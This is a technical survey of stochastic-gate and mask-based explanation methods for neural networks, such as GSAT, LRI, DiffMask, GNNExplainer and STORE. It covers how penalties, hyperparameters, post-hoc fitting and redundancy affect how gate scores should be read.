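Other methods limit how many features pass instead of how far the gates move from a prior. L2X fixes the number at k. STG, the method of *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, adds to the loss λ times the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of Φ(μ/σ) over the features.

For a single on/off gate, the count penalty gives (1 − p)D + λp. This is a straight line in p, so the minimum lies at one end. The gate opens fully if D is greater than λ and closes fully if D is smaller. The results for three features, with the predictor fixed as before, are:

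| Penalty | D = 0.5 | D = 0.05 | D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, r = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Expected count, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed number, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count penalty gives a clean list of features but discards the small contribution, while the KL penalty keeps a graded score but leaves the gates on irrelevant features half open.

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* also links the count penalty to mutual information. Choosing the k features with the most information about the label is equivalent to choosing keep probabilities that sum to at most k, provided that each of the k features is strongly relevant and the remaining features add nothing once the k are known. When the −OH and the methyl always occur together, neither is strongly relevant.

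The value of r determines how closely the KL penalty resembles a count of open gates. At r = 0.5 the penalty is the same for a fully closed gate as for a fully open one, so it discourages certainty without favoring either state. At r = 0.7 the penalty is 1.20 for a closed gate and 0.36 for an open one, so it discourages closing more than opening. At r = 0.01 it is 0.01 for a closed gate and 4.6 for an open one, which is close to a count penalty of 4.6β per open gate.

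Miao and colleagues argue that limits on size or connectedness bias the explanation. The groups that make a molecule soluble, such as −OH and −NH₂, are similar in size, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to −C₁₀H₉. A limit of two atoms would leave out most of −C₁₀H₉, and a limit of ten would add irrelevant atoms to the chlorine. Relevant groups may also lie far apart in one molecule, and requiring the explanation to be connected would then either leave out a group or include the atoms between them.

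This is a good argument against a fixed number, but the KL penalty is also biased toward small groups. At r = 0.5, each fully open gate adds 0.69β to the penalty, so ten atoms add ten times as much as one. A group of ten atoms may also be recognizable from any nine of them. Closing one gate then barely affects the prediction, so each atom's gate can stay near r even though the group as a whole decides the label.

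An information penalty can favor small explanations more strongly when the method adds no noise. IB-subgraph, an earlier bottleneck method, picks one definite subgraph for each input. All the randomness in G_S then comes from the input, so I(G_S; G) equals the entropy of G_S. There are fewer small graphs than large ones, so their maximum entropy is lower, and minimizing entropy tends to produce small subgraphs. GSAT can instead lower I(G_S; G) by adding noise.

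The experiments support the KL penalty but do not isolate the effect of size. On a synthetic dataset called Spurious-Motif, Miao and colleagues replaced it with an ℓ1 penalty, which for on/off gates is the expected number of open gates. Each graph consists of a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) and a small pattern (a cycle, house or crane) that determines the label. The KL penalty found the pattern's edges more reliably, even after a search over ℓ1 strengths from 0.00001 to 1. But every graph in this test has a single pattern, so limits on size and connectedness do little harm. To test scattered patterns, Miao and colleagues trained GSAT on graphs with two or three houses, and their pictures show it marking the separate houses correctly. On digit images, where the relevant region varies in size, GSAT also beat GraphMask, which penalizes the number of edges kept. However, GraphMask explains a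 fixed model, so the gap may come from joint training as much as from the penalty.

### Choosing β and r without known answers

The formula for one gate shows the effect of a badly chosen β. At β = 1 and r = 0.5, even the −OH, with D = 0.5, reaches only 0.62, and the slightly useful group stays at 0.51. The mask is almost flat, and the −OH is missing from the predictor's input more than a third of the time. At β = 0.01, the slightly useful group reaches 0.99, the score the −OH had at β = 0.1. A weak penalty also allows a gate to open for a chance pattern in the training data, since even a tiny D is enough.

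At β = 0 there is no penalty to keep noise on irrelevant features. Miao and colleagues tested the effect of removing the penalty on Spurious-Motif, where a parameter b sets how often the base matches the pattern in the training data. The two are unrelated in the training data when b = 1/3, and they are always unrelated in the test data. The mask's score is the probability, in percent, that a random edge from the pattern ranks above a random edge outside it, so chance gives 50. With b = 0.5 and a graph network called GIN, removing the penalty lowered this score from 80 to 66.

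Removing the randomness lowered the score more. When GSAT multiplied each edge by its keep probability instead of drawing a gate, the score fell to 60 with the penalty still in place. A likely reason is that the predictor can undo multiplication by a constant keep probability, such as 0.7, by scaling the edge back up, so the penalty limits what the predictor receives only if that edge is actually missing in 30 percent of draws.

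In real applications nobody knows which edges should rank highest, so developers tune their settings for predictive performance. Miao and colleagues chose every setting for both LRI methods by how well the model classified held-out validation data. They divided the summed penalty by the number of points and tried β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For LRI-Bernoulli they tried r = 0.5 and 0.7. For LRI-Gaussian they fixed σ at 1 and rescaled the coordinates so that only about 5 or 10 percent were smaller than 1 in absolute value, which made the reference noise small compared with most coordinates.

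GSAT sets β to 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, instead of tuning it. This turns the sum over edges into an average, but it also lowers the penalty for opening each gate in a larger graph. With D = 0.01 and r = 0.5, an edge's gate reaches 0.56 in a graph of 25 edges (β = 0.04) and 0.92 in a graph of 250 edges (β = 0.004). Scores from graphs of very different sizes may therefore not be comparable.

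GSAT sets r to 0.7 on most datasets and 0.5 on two. Its masks were best with r between 0.5 and 0.9, and became worse or more variable as r approached 0. Miao and colleagues advise against values below 0.5 in LRI-Bernoulli because a gate is most random when it opens half the time. But a more random gate does not always let less information through. A gate that opens 10 percent of the time is more predictable than one that opens half the time, yet it lets less through. A more practical reason to avoid low values may be that a predictor learns slowly from features it rarely receives.

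In GSAT's results, the settings with the best accuracy did not always give the best masks, so tuning on prediction may select a worse mask. With b = 0.9 and the GIN network, removing the penalty raised test accuracy from 44 to 50 percent but lowered the mask score from 72 to 66, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have dropped the penalty. Accuracy varied by more than 5 points between random starts, so that gain may be due to chance. With another graph network, PNA, removing the penalty lowered both accuracy (from 57 to 54 percent) and the mask score (from 89 to 81).

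Prediction accuracy was a better guide in one of STG's tests. The data had 500 columns, of which five determined the class, 15 were noisy mixtures of those five, and 480 were irrelevant. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* varied λ from 0.01 to 10 and found a wide range in which the method kept exactly five columns. Accuracy also peaked at five, so a user who did not know the right number could have found it. However, the mixtures were less useful for prediction than the original five because they were noisier, whereas exact duplicates would have been equally useful.

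### Raising the penalty gradually

In the calculation for one gate, D describes a predictor that has already learned to use the feature. At the start of training the predictor has learned nothing, so closing the −OH gate harms its predictions no more than closing the ring's gate. A count penalty at full strength then pushes both gates towards zero. If the −OH gate closes before the predictor has learned to use the −OH group, the predictor may never get enough examples to learn from. A KL penalty with r = 0.5 reduces this risk, because a gate with D = 0 still opens half the time.

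Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, pulls its masks towards zero and therefore starts with almost no penalty. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the average mask value, and λ grows over the course of training:

λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max,

where t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. A quarter of the way through, the penalty is at 6 percent of its final strength. Halfway through it is at 25 percent, and it reaches 81 percent only when nine tenths of the training is over. The predictor has time to find useful features before leaving them open becomes expensive.

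Ellinson and colleagues explain that too much emphasis on small masks early in training can lead to a poor solution that training can't escape. They compared constant, linear, quadratic and cubic schedules on synthetic data in which the sign of one input decides which other inputs matter. In half of the cases, the label depends on the product of two inputs, so a gate that closes early on one of them also makes the other look irrelevant. Ellinson and colleagues report that training with the quadratic schedule reached a lower final loss and identified the relevant features more accurately. The user still has to choose λ_max, which sets the balance between prediction and small masks at the end of training.

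GSAT changes r instead of the weight on the penalty. Training starts at r = 0.9, which pulls the gates towards nearly open, and r falls by 0.1 every ten passes until it reaches 0.7 or 0.5. LRI can achieve a similar effect by first training the predictor alone on the full input, for 200 of 300 passes on two of the datasets, before adding the selector. The predictor then already depends on certain features when the noise is introduced, so closing their gates raises the loss from the start.

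## Fitting gates to a model that is already trained

When LRI adds a selector to a pretrained predictor, both networks keep learning, so the finished model differs from the pretrained one. Post-hoc gating leaves the model as it is. Suppose a company already screens molecules with a solubility model and wants to know what that model relies on. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the full molecule and record its output, say 0.95 for "soluble".
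2. Sample a gate for each feature and put a replacement value in place of every blocked feature.
3. Run the same model on the gated molecule and compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the gates to block more of the input while keeping the outputs close. Gradients pass through the model to reach the gates, but the model's weights stay fixed.

The gates are fitted to the model's own output, not to the label. If the model wrongly predicts that a molecule is soluble, the gates have to preserve that mistake, which helps anyone trying to find its cause.

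### Gates read from hidden layers

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) applies this procedure to language models in a method called DiffMask. The model first processes the whole text. At each layer, a small network takes the model's internal states up to that point and outputs a gate value for each token (a word or part of a word). These are hard concrete gates, so their values can be exactly 0. DiffMask multiplies each token's values across layers, so a 0 at any layer removes the token completely. It replaces every removed token with the same vector b, which it learns along with the gates, because a vector of zeros might mean something to the model.

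DiffMask makes the number of open gates as small as possible while keeping the change in output, D, within a margin m. In training this becomes

number of open gates + λ(D − m),

where λ rises whenever D is above m and falls whenever D is below it. The user therefore chooses how much the output may change, which is easier to interpret than the price β in an information bottleneck.

The gates depend on hidden layers because of a problem that De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. They trained a small model to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer "yes" keeps a single 8 and leaves out other digits the model used. The model must have counted all the 8s and 1s, because it was right more than 99 percent of the time. The first layer doesn't show which digits the question is about, so DiffMask's gates kept every digit when they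 could read only that layer. When they could read the next layer, they kept only the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues also knew which hidden states the model had to use. The divergence between DiffMask's scores and this known answer was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for the exact search.

On BERT, a widely used language model, DiffMask hid 46 percent of the tokens in a sentiment task without hurting performance (F1 was 38.3 percent, against 37.9 on the full text). In a question-answering task, one question was where the Broncos football team had practised, and the passage also named the team's hotel. The gates dropped the hotel only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

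These results depend on the small networks whose outputs set the gates. The results show that the hidden states contain enough information to predict which tokens the model can do without, but the model itself may not use that information. Hindsight bias can also return in late layers, where the hidden states already contain most of the answer. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the gates to each input separately instead of training shared networks, the masks again resembled those of the exact search.

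*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They tested it on a model that counts the red patches in a 3 × 3 grid with perfect accuracy. They reasoned that the model needs either all the red patches or all the others, and in their examples only Vision DiffMask consistently marked one of these two sets.

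The second set shows that a learned replacement can itself give the model evidence. If the mask hides every red patch and the count stays right, the model must be treating the replacement vector as red. In the solubility model, a replacement that looked like an −OH would let the gates hide the real −OH without changing the output.

Vision DiffMask also separates kept patches from dropped ones better than it ranks the kept ones. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Nalmpantis and colleagues removed patches in order of their scores and measured the total change in output. Removing the lowest-scored patches first changed the output less with Vision DiffMask than with any rival method (17.4 against 26.1 for the next best). Removing the highest-scored patches first should change the output a lot, but the change was only 39.3 with Vision DiffMask, against 50.5 for the best rival. They attribute the weaker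 second result to the method's sharp boundaries, which give all the patches of an airplane nearly the same score.

### Noise inside the network, measured in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put the gates inside an image classifier instead of on its pixels. At one internal layer they replace each activation h with

wh + (1 − w)ε,

where w is a learned weight between 0 and 1, and ε is normal noise with the mean and variance that this activation has across many images. At w = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at w = 0 only noise passes. The fitting minimizes the cross-entropy for a target class plus β times the information that the layer still carries.

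The score for each activation is the KL divergence between the noisy activation and pure noise. For an activation that lies a standard deviations from its mean, this equals

−log(1 − w) + ½[(1 − w)² + w²a² − 1],

which gives bits after division by log 2. With a = 1, the score is 0 bits at w = 0, 0.64 bits at w = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at w = 0.9. Summing over all the activations at one location and stretching the result to the size of the image gives a heatmap. Schulz and colleagues treat the activations as independent, which can only overestimate the total, so the sum is an upper bound on the information that passes.

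The method has two versions. The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a separate set of weights to each image in ten steps, starting from w = 0.993 so that the network's behavior barely changes at first. The Readout Bottleneck trains a second network to predict the weights from the classifier's internal layers, so a new image needs no fitting. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the idea to language models and adds up the information for each token.

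A heatmap in bits has a natural zero, unlike most attribution scores. If a region has zero bits, the network can predict the target class without it. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use such a region when there is no noise. If the solubility model uses both the −OH and the methyl on every ordinary molecule, the bottleneck can still replace the −OH with noise and give it zero bits.

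The Per-Sample Bottleneck also changes the output it is supposed to explain. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 classified 76.0 percent of images correctly without noise and 98.4 percent with a bottleneck fitted towards the correct class. The noise therefore corrected a wrong answer on at least 22 percent of the images. They explain that the bottleneck removes evidence against the target class. The heatmap for such an image shows how the network could have reached the correct answer, but not why it gave the wrong one. DiffMask's limit on the change in output is designed to prevent this.

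### Masks on the edges of a graph

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge that a graph network uses in one prediction. It maximizes the probability of the predicted class on the weighted graph, while penalizing the sum of the weights and weights far from both 0 and 1. It then drops edges whose weights fall below a threshold. It starts over for each new prediction.

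GNNExplainer does not sample edges at random. Ying and colleagues derive it from an average over random subgraphs, but then run the model once on the average graph. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) also describes this shortcut. The derivation assumes that the model's loss is convex, which it isn't for a neural network. Even a convex loss could be lower on the average graph than on average across the random subgraphs, so a low loss on the average graph doesn't guarantee a low average loss across the subgraphs. Suppose a model gives 0.95 for "soluble" with an edge and 0.05 without it. If the edge is present in half the draws, the average is 0.50. On a single graph where that edge has weight 0.5, the model might still give 0.90, so GNNExplainer could accept that weight even though the prediction fails in half of all sampled graphs.

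PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), returns to sampling gates at random. A small network takes the frozen model's representations of the two nodes that an edge joins and outputs the probability of keeping that edge. Binary concrete gates use these probabilities to sample graphs, and the small network is trained so that the frozen model's outputs on the sampled graphs match its output on the full graph. Since all edges in all graphs share one network, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further fitting. GraphMask adds a gate for each edge at each layer of the model and, according to *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), replaces a dropped edge with a learned baseline, much as DiffMask does for tokens.

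| Method | What it gates | What replaces blocked input | What the fitting preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMask | Tokens or hidden states | Learned vector | Full output, within a margin |
| Vision DiffMask | Image patches | Learned vector | Full output, within a margin |
| Bottleneck attribution | Activations in one layer | Noise with typical mean and variance | Target class |
| GNNExplainer | Edges and node features | Low edge weight; feature values drawn from the data | Predicted class |
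| PGExplainer | Edges | Low edge weight | Full output |

All these methods need gradients from the model, which an outside auditor may not have. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) shows how to train on/off gates using only the model's outputs. The method, FEX, uses reinforcement learning to favor masks with a high f/K, where f is the model's score for the class on the masked input and K is the number of features kept. Pan and colleagues report that FEX takes over 97 percent less time per explanation, and 70 percent less memory, than traditional methods that work with any model. But a mask can have a high f/K even if it changes the model's output. For example, keeping one feature with f = 0.50 gives an f/K of 0.50, which is higher than the 0.475 from keeping two features with f = 0.95.

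### The case against post-hoc masks

In the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues object to post-hoc gating in general. Ordinary training finds the best predictor for complete graphs. Post-hoc gating then looks for the masks that lose the least information under that predictor, without improving the predictor for masked graphs. They call this a one-step projection and argue that its result depends heavily on the initial predictor, and that only joint training can find the best pair of predictor and masks.

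They tested this on two datasets. In Ba-2Motif, each graph has a house or a five-node cycle attached to a random base, and the label depends on which one. Mutag contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They ran GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and GSAT with ten random seeds each, and gave the post-hoc methods a differently seeded pretrained model each time. The pretrained models were all about 100 percent accurate on Ba-2Motif and 90 percent accurate on Mutag, but the quality of the post-hoc masks varied widely from seed to seed.

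On Mutag, the masks from PGExplainer and GraphMask also got much worse as the fitting loss fell. The good masks came in the first five to ten passes through the data, while the loss was still high. Miao and colleagues think the gates had begun to depend on irrelevant details that happened to separate the training graphs. They note that the original papers on these methods advise only a few passes, but a user without known answers to check against can't tell when to stop. On Ba-2Motif, by contrast, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its masks were poor.

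This is strong evidence against using post-hoc masks to discover which patterns determine a label. It is weaker evidence that the masks misdescribe the models, because the experiment compared them with the expected patterns, not with the patterns the models used. If one pretrained model uses the −OH and another uses the methyl, faithful masks should differ between them, but a comparison with the pattern a chemist expects would count one mask as wrong. The seeds for the model and the explainer also changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the variation. Refitting the explainer to a fixed model would isolate the explainer's effect. De Cao and colleagues did this with DiffMask on a BERT sentiment model, using five seeds, and the token scores, which run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

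Joint training explains a different model from the one already trained. Suppose the company's solubility model uses only the methyl. A GSAT model trained on the same molecules may use the −OH, and its mask may be faithful to that model, but the mask wouldn't explain the screening decisions the company has already made. Starting GSAT from the company's own model doesn't remove the problem, because training then changes the weights. Miao and colleagues report that starting from a trained model can improve accuracy, which requires some predictions to change.

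### Why a frozen model misreads a masked graph

Part of the objection remains even when the frozen model is the right one to explain. Chen, Ni and colleagues point out in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* that most graph models learn from edges that are either present or absent. While the gates are being fitted, the model instead receives edges with weights such as 0.3, and the penalty on mask size pushes most weights further towards zero. A graph network combines messages from neighbouring nodes, so low weights can produce totals unlike any it received in training. This distribution shift affects the gradients as well as the output, so the gates can learn from errors unrelated to which edges matter.

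Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on BA-2motifs, which Miao and colleagues call Ba-2Motif. Their model classified one graph correctly when every edge weight was 1. It misclassified the same graph when the weights were 0.9 on the motif (the house or cycle) and 0.3 on the base, even though a good mask would look much like this. Accuracy was high only when the weights on both motif and base edges were near 1.

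Their method, STORE, trains a surrogate that can handle such weights and explains the surrogate instead:

1. Fit an ordinary explainer, such as PGExplainer, to the original model, and mark the 90 percent of edges with the highest scores.
2. Make a weighted copy of each training graph, with high random weights on the marked edges and low ones on the rest.
3. Train the surrogate to predict the labels of the original graphs and of the weighted copies.
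4. Fit the explainer again, this time to the surrogate, and repeat with the top 70 percent of edges and then the top 50 percent.

The weights come from two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, that hardly overlap. For example, if their means are 0.5 apart, near 0.25 and 0.75, each curve has a standard deviation of 0.11. A weight from the lower curve then exceeds one from the upper curve in about one in a thousand pairs.

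Chen and colleagues added STORE to five explainers on five datasets, training a new model for each of ten seeds. They measured AUC, the ranking score that Miao and colleagues used on Spurious-Motif, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one type of graph network, STORE raised the average AUC in 23 of 25 cases. PGExplainer's average rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on BA-2motifs and from 0.53 to 0.77 on MUTAG. In the other two cases, the average fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.595 and from 0.799 to 0.783. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between seeds, but 23 gains in 25 cases are unlikely to be due to chance. PGExplainer's own results on BA-2motifs had a standard deviation of 0.33, consistent with the instability that Miao and colleagues found.

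### Does the surrogate's mask explain the original?

AUC again compares masks with the expected patterns, so these gains don't show whether the masks describe the original model. The surrogate learns from the labels in the data, not from the original's outputs, and its loss doesn't reward copying the original's mistakes. On test graphs, the two models made the same prediction for 93.5 percent of BA-2motifs, 80.3 percent of MUTAG and 82.8 percent of Fluoride-Carbonyl, a third dataset. Two models with the same accuracies as these but independent errors would agree on 87.0, 65.5 and 62.6 percent. The surrogate's agreement with the original is therefore only about halfway between those levels and full agreement. The surrogate disagrees with the original on about one MUTAG molecule in five, and its masks for those molecules can't explain what the original predicted.

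Chen and colleagues also fitted explainers to the original model and the surrogate and compared their top-ranked edges, which overlapped by 77 to 90 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but they also argue that explainers fitted to the original are unreliable. If so, the overlap doesn't show that the surrogate's masks are right.

Chen and colleagues also tested their models with different weights on the expected pattern and on the rest of the graph. On MUTAG, the original model often stayed accurate when the expected pattern had low weights and the rest had high ones. They suggest that it may have been using spurious background structure. The surrogate relied more on the expected pattern. That may make it a better model, but if the original did use the background, STORE has removed the behavior that an explanation should reveal.

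Chen and colleagues defend the surrogate by proving that it shares the original model's explanation if three conditions hold. Each input must have a unique explanation, that explanation must stay the same when other parts of the graph are added, and both models must be close to the best possible accuracy. The −OH and methyl dataset fails the uniqueness condition. MUTAG may fail the accuracy condition, since the original model was right on only 77 percent of test molecules, while the models that Miao and colleagues pretrained on their version of the data reached about 90 percent. The proof would also cover any other accurate model, including one trained jointly with its gates. It therefore matters little which model a mask comes from when the conditions hold, but the dispute is about cases where accurate models rely on different things.

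### Choosing by the model that needs explaining

If the goal is to explain the predictions of a model already in use, the gates should be fitted to that model with its weights fixed. Refitting them with several seeds helps show how much of the mask comes from the fitting. A surrogate model can help if the frozen model handles partial masks badly, but the surrogate's masks still need to be tested on the original model, and they don't apply to inputs where the two models disagree.

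Joint training is the better choice if no model is in use yet and the jointly trained model is the one that will be deployed. It is also better when the question is about the data, such as which groups make molecules soluble, because then no particular model needs explaining. Comparing several jointly trained models with different seeds may also show that the −OH and the methyl can substitute for each other, which a single mask would not show.

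## Reading the trained gates

After training, the selector gives each feature of a molecule a number. The same number can mean different things under different gates and penalties, so readers need to know which gate and penalty produced a mask before they interpret it.

### Which number to read

The number to read from an on/off gate is its keep probability p. A softened gate also has an average value, which differs from p. GSAT draws its gates at temperature 1, where a gate with p = 0.9 has an average value of 0.82 and one with p = 0.7 averages 0.64. Miao and colleagues read p, which is easier to interpret because the penalty is also a function of p.

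A trained STG gate can be read as any of three numbers. If training ends with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the gate's value without noise is 0.1. With noise, the gate is at least partly open in 58 percent of draws, and its average value is 0.25. The usual choice is the value without noise. In ProtoGate, Jiang and colleagues count a feature as selected whenever its gate value is above zero, so a feature with a gate value of 0.1 would be selected.

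How much such a feature contributes depends on the predictor. A neural network can learn to undo the scaling, but ProtoGate's predictor has no trainable weights. It compares the masked row with masked training rows and predicts the most common label among the nearest ones. If two rows both have a gate value of 0.1 for a column, that column adds a hundredth of what it would add without the gates to the squared distance between them.

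LRI-Gaussian shifts points instead of blocking them, and each point's score is the determinant of its covariance matrix Σ, which is the product of the noise variances along the three main axes. A low score means that little noise remains and the point is important. But the determinant doesn't show how the noise varies by direction. A point with variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 has a determinant of 0.01, and so does a point with three variances of about 0.215. The first point's position matters a great deal in one direction and not at all in the other two, while the second's matters moderately in every direction.

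| Gate | Number to read | Unused feature | Heavily used feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off or concrete, KL penalty | Keep probability p | r | Near 1 |
| STG, count penalty | Gate value without noise | 0 | Up to 1 |
| LRI-Gaussian | Determinant of Σ | σ³ in three dimensions | Near 0 |
| Noise inside a layer | Bits | 0 | No upper limit |

### Unused features rest at r

Under the KL penalty, a gate that makes no difference to the prediction settles at r. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that fully settled scores from such methods are either r or 1. With r = 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives no evidence that the model used the feature, though it may look like "half important".

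The calculation for one gate suggests a better scale. Rearranged, it becomes

logit(p) − logit(r) = D/β,

where D is the rise in loss from closing the gate. The left side is zero for an unused feature, whatever r is. A keep probability of 0.9 gives 2.2 when r = 0.5 but only 1.35 when r = 0.7, so the same p is weaker evidence in the second case. A clearly negative value would mean that the model predicts better without the feature. Small deviations in either direction mean little, because a selector can't set every gate exactly.

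The resting value can differ from the r a paper lists. On some datasets, including Mutag, GSAT puts gates on atoms and keeps a bond only if both of its atoms' gates are open. Mutag has r = 0.5, so a bond between two unused atoms rests at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A bond between an atom whose gate is fully open and an unused atom scores 0.5.

GSAT's falling schedule for r also affects how to read a gate's score, because Miao and colleagues report results from the training pass with the best validation performance. If that is pass 15, the penalty was still pulling gates towards 0.8, so a score of 0.8 is not evidence that the model uses the input.

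Pictures can hide the resting value completely. In GSAT's figures, the darkness of an edge shows

(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest keep probabilities in that graph. If a molecule's three bonds have keep probabilities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the figure shows them at 0, 0.5 and 1. A molecule with scores of 0.50, 0.745 and 0.99 produces the same picture. This is most misleading for a molecule that fails to dissolve because it has no −OH group. There may be nothing in it for the selector to find, but the rescaled picture still has a darkest bond.

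### Ranking and thresholding

To turn scores into an explanation, a user can keep every feature that scores above a threshold, or the k highest-ranked features. The threshold has to be clearly above r. With r = 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would keep the carbon ring along with the −OH. A threshold just above r would also keep features whose gates ended slightly high by chance.

Miao and colleagues rank the features, so they don't have to choose a threshold. Raising every score within a molecule by the same amount doesn't change the order. But a ranking always puts some features at the top, even when all the gates are at rest, and the user still has to decide how far down the list to go.

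In ActsTrack, Miao and colleagues' dataset of simulated particle collisions, the label depends on whether a Z boson decayed into two muons. Each muon leaves about 12 hits on the detector. With the Point Transformer network, 88 percent of LRI-Gaussian's top 12 hits came from the muons, compared with 75 percent of its top 24. Miao and colleagues chose these cutoffs because they knew how many hits to expect, but a user looking for an unknown pattern wouldn't know how many of the top hits to examine.

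Sometimes only the top of the ranking is informative. In the protein data, 73 percent of LRI-Bernoulli's top 20 amino acids lay in the binding site, compared with 45 percent for a random choice. Over the whole list, though, an amino acid in the site ranked above one outside it only 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Miao and colleagues suggest that only part of the binding site decides how strongly the molecule binds, in which case low-ranked amino acids in the site are not errors.

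These results cover only positive examples, such as collisions with the decay, because negative examples have no marked pattern. They don't show what a ranking looks like when the pattern is absent.

### When two features carry the same information

Redundancy can make a score misleading even when the user knows r. Take the −OH and methyl groups again, with keep probabilities p and q and a loss that rises by L only when both gates are closed. Closing the −OH gate then costs (1 − q)L on average, and closing the methyl gate costs (1 − p)L. With r = 0.5, the rule for one gate gives

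logit(p) = (L/β)(1 − q) and logit(q) = (L/β)(1 − p).

As given earlier, the best solution has both gates at 0.76 when L/β = 5, and one gate at 0.99 and the other at 0.52 when L/β = 10. The change happens at about L/β = 5.9. Below that value, the only stable solution has both gates equally open. Above it, any small difference between the gates grows until one is almost fully open and the other is nearly at rest. The loss is symmetric, so which gate opens is arbitrary.

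Both outcomes are easy to misread. At L/β = 5, a group with no substitute would score 0.993, so two scores of 0.76 make one decisive piece of information look like two minor ones. At L/β = 10, one group appears to decide the label and the other appears almost irrelevant, although swapping them would change nothing.

More copies make the problem worse. With ten identical features and L/β = 10, all ten gates stay at about 0.50. A random draw closes all ten only about once in a thousand times, so the predictor almost always receives at least one copy, and no single gate is worth opening further. The mask makes it look as though none of the ten features matters, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

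Like the calculation for one gate, these figures are only an illustration, and one group may be easier for a real selector to recognize than the other. But they show why it helps to look at the scores from each random seed separately. If −OH scores higher in half the runs and methyl in the other half, each has an average score of (0.99 + 0.52)/2, which is again 0.76. The average is therefore the same as when the two groups share credit in every run. The individual scores distinguish the two cases, because groups that share credit are both high in the same run, which rarely happens when only one is favored at a time. Agreement between runs is less informative, because at L/β = 5 every run would give the same two scores even though the groups would still be interchangeable.

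### What the shape of the noise adds

The determinant of Σ measures how much noise remains on a point, and the matrix also gives the direction of that noise. ActsTrack provides a test of whether this direction is meaningful, because a magnetic field bends the muons' paths in the plane perpendicular to the field. The noise should stretch along the path, where shifts affect the prediction least.

Miao and colleagues compared the longest axis of the noise in this plane with the particle's direction of motion at ten field strengths from 2 to 20 tesla. The average angle between them rose from 5.1 degrees at 2 tesla to 7.9 degrees at 20 tesla. A random axis would average 45 degrees. A gradient method called GradGeo estimates the particle's path as perpendicular to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Its average angle ranged from 19 to 39 degrees.

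The ratio between the shorter and longer axes of the noise also followed the strength of the field, up to a constant factor. Miao and colleagues explain that the shorter axis points along the force that bends the path, and that this force is proportional to the field. Their explanation is based on physical intuition and isn't derived from the training objective. Calculating the field in tesla from the ratio would still require knowing the constant.

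The direction result is stronger evidence than a match with human expectations, because the simulation supplies the particles' true momenta and Miao and colleagues didn't use them for training. It supports the claim that the noise measures how sensitive the prediction is to shifts in different directions, and that this sensitivity reflects a physical property of the data. It doesn't show that the predictor calculates the direction or curvature of a path. It also doesn't show that LRI-Gaussian explains a given model better than GradGeo does, because GradGeo explained models trained without noise.

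The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, the straight line from the center of the collision to each hit. Muons start at the center, so this line already points roughly along their path. A muon with a momentum of 46 GeV, about half the mass of the Z boson, moving at right angles to the field would follow a path with a radius of 76 meters at 2 tesla and 7.6 meters at 20 tesla. One meter from the center, its direction would differ from the straight line by 0.4 and 3.8 degrees, respectively. A selector could therefore achieve a small angle by stretching the noise outward from the center, without following any particular path. It would still have to learn that outward shifts do little harm, and this shortcut alone wouldn't explain why the ratio of the axes follows the field.

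### Sampled masks and averaged gates

A keep probability is how often a feature gets through, but the model may not use it as a frequency when it makes a prediction. It can either average the predictor's outputs over many sampled masks or take a shortcut like GNNExplainer's, which runs the predictor once with every edge multiplied by its keep probability.

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) shows that running the predictor once on averaged edges generally gives a different answer from averaging its outputs over sampled graphs. The two agree if the predictor's output is linear in the edge weights, but the output of even a simple two-layer graph network is not. In such a network, information can pass from an atom to its neighbor and back over the same bond, and each crossing multiplies it by the bond's weight. If the bond is kept with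 probability p = 0.5, the graph with averaged edges returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the signal. In a sampled graph, the bond is either there for both crossings or missing for both, so the average return is 0.5.

The difference can change the predicted label. Chen and colleagues give an example graph where the average prediction over sampled subgraphs is "house", but a single run on the averaged edges gives "cycle". A reader who took the mask as the reason for "cycle" would be using it to explain a prediction that the sampled subgraphs don't support.

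They treat GSAT as a method that predicts from averaged edges. GSAT does draw new gates in every training pass, but these gates are soft. At temperature 1, a gate with p = 0.5 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so an unused edge is usually weakened but almost never removed. The predictor is therefore rarely trained on the subgraphs that the keep probabilities seem to describe.

Chen and colleagues replaced GSAT's edge scores with random ones that had the same mean and spread, then measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. A prediction that depends on the scores should change when they are randomized. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions moved only a third to a half as much as predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

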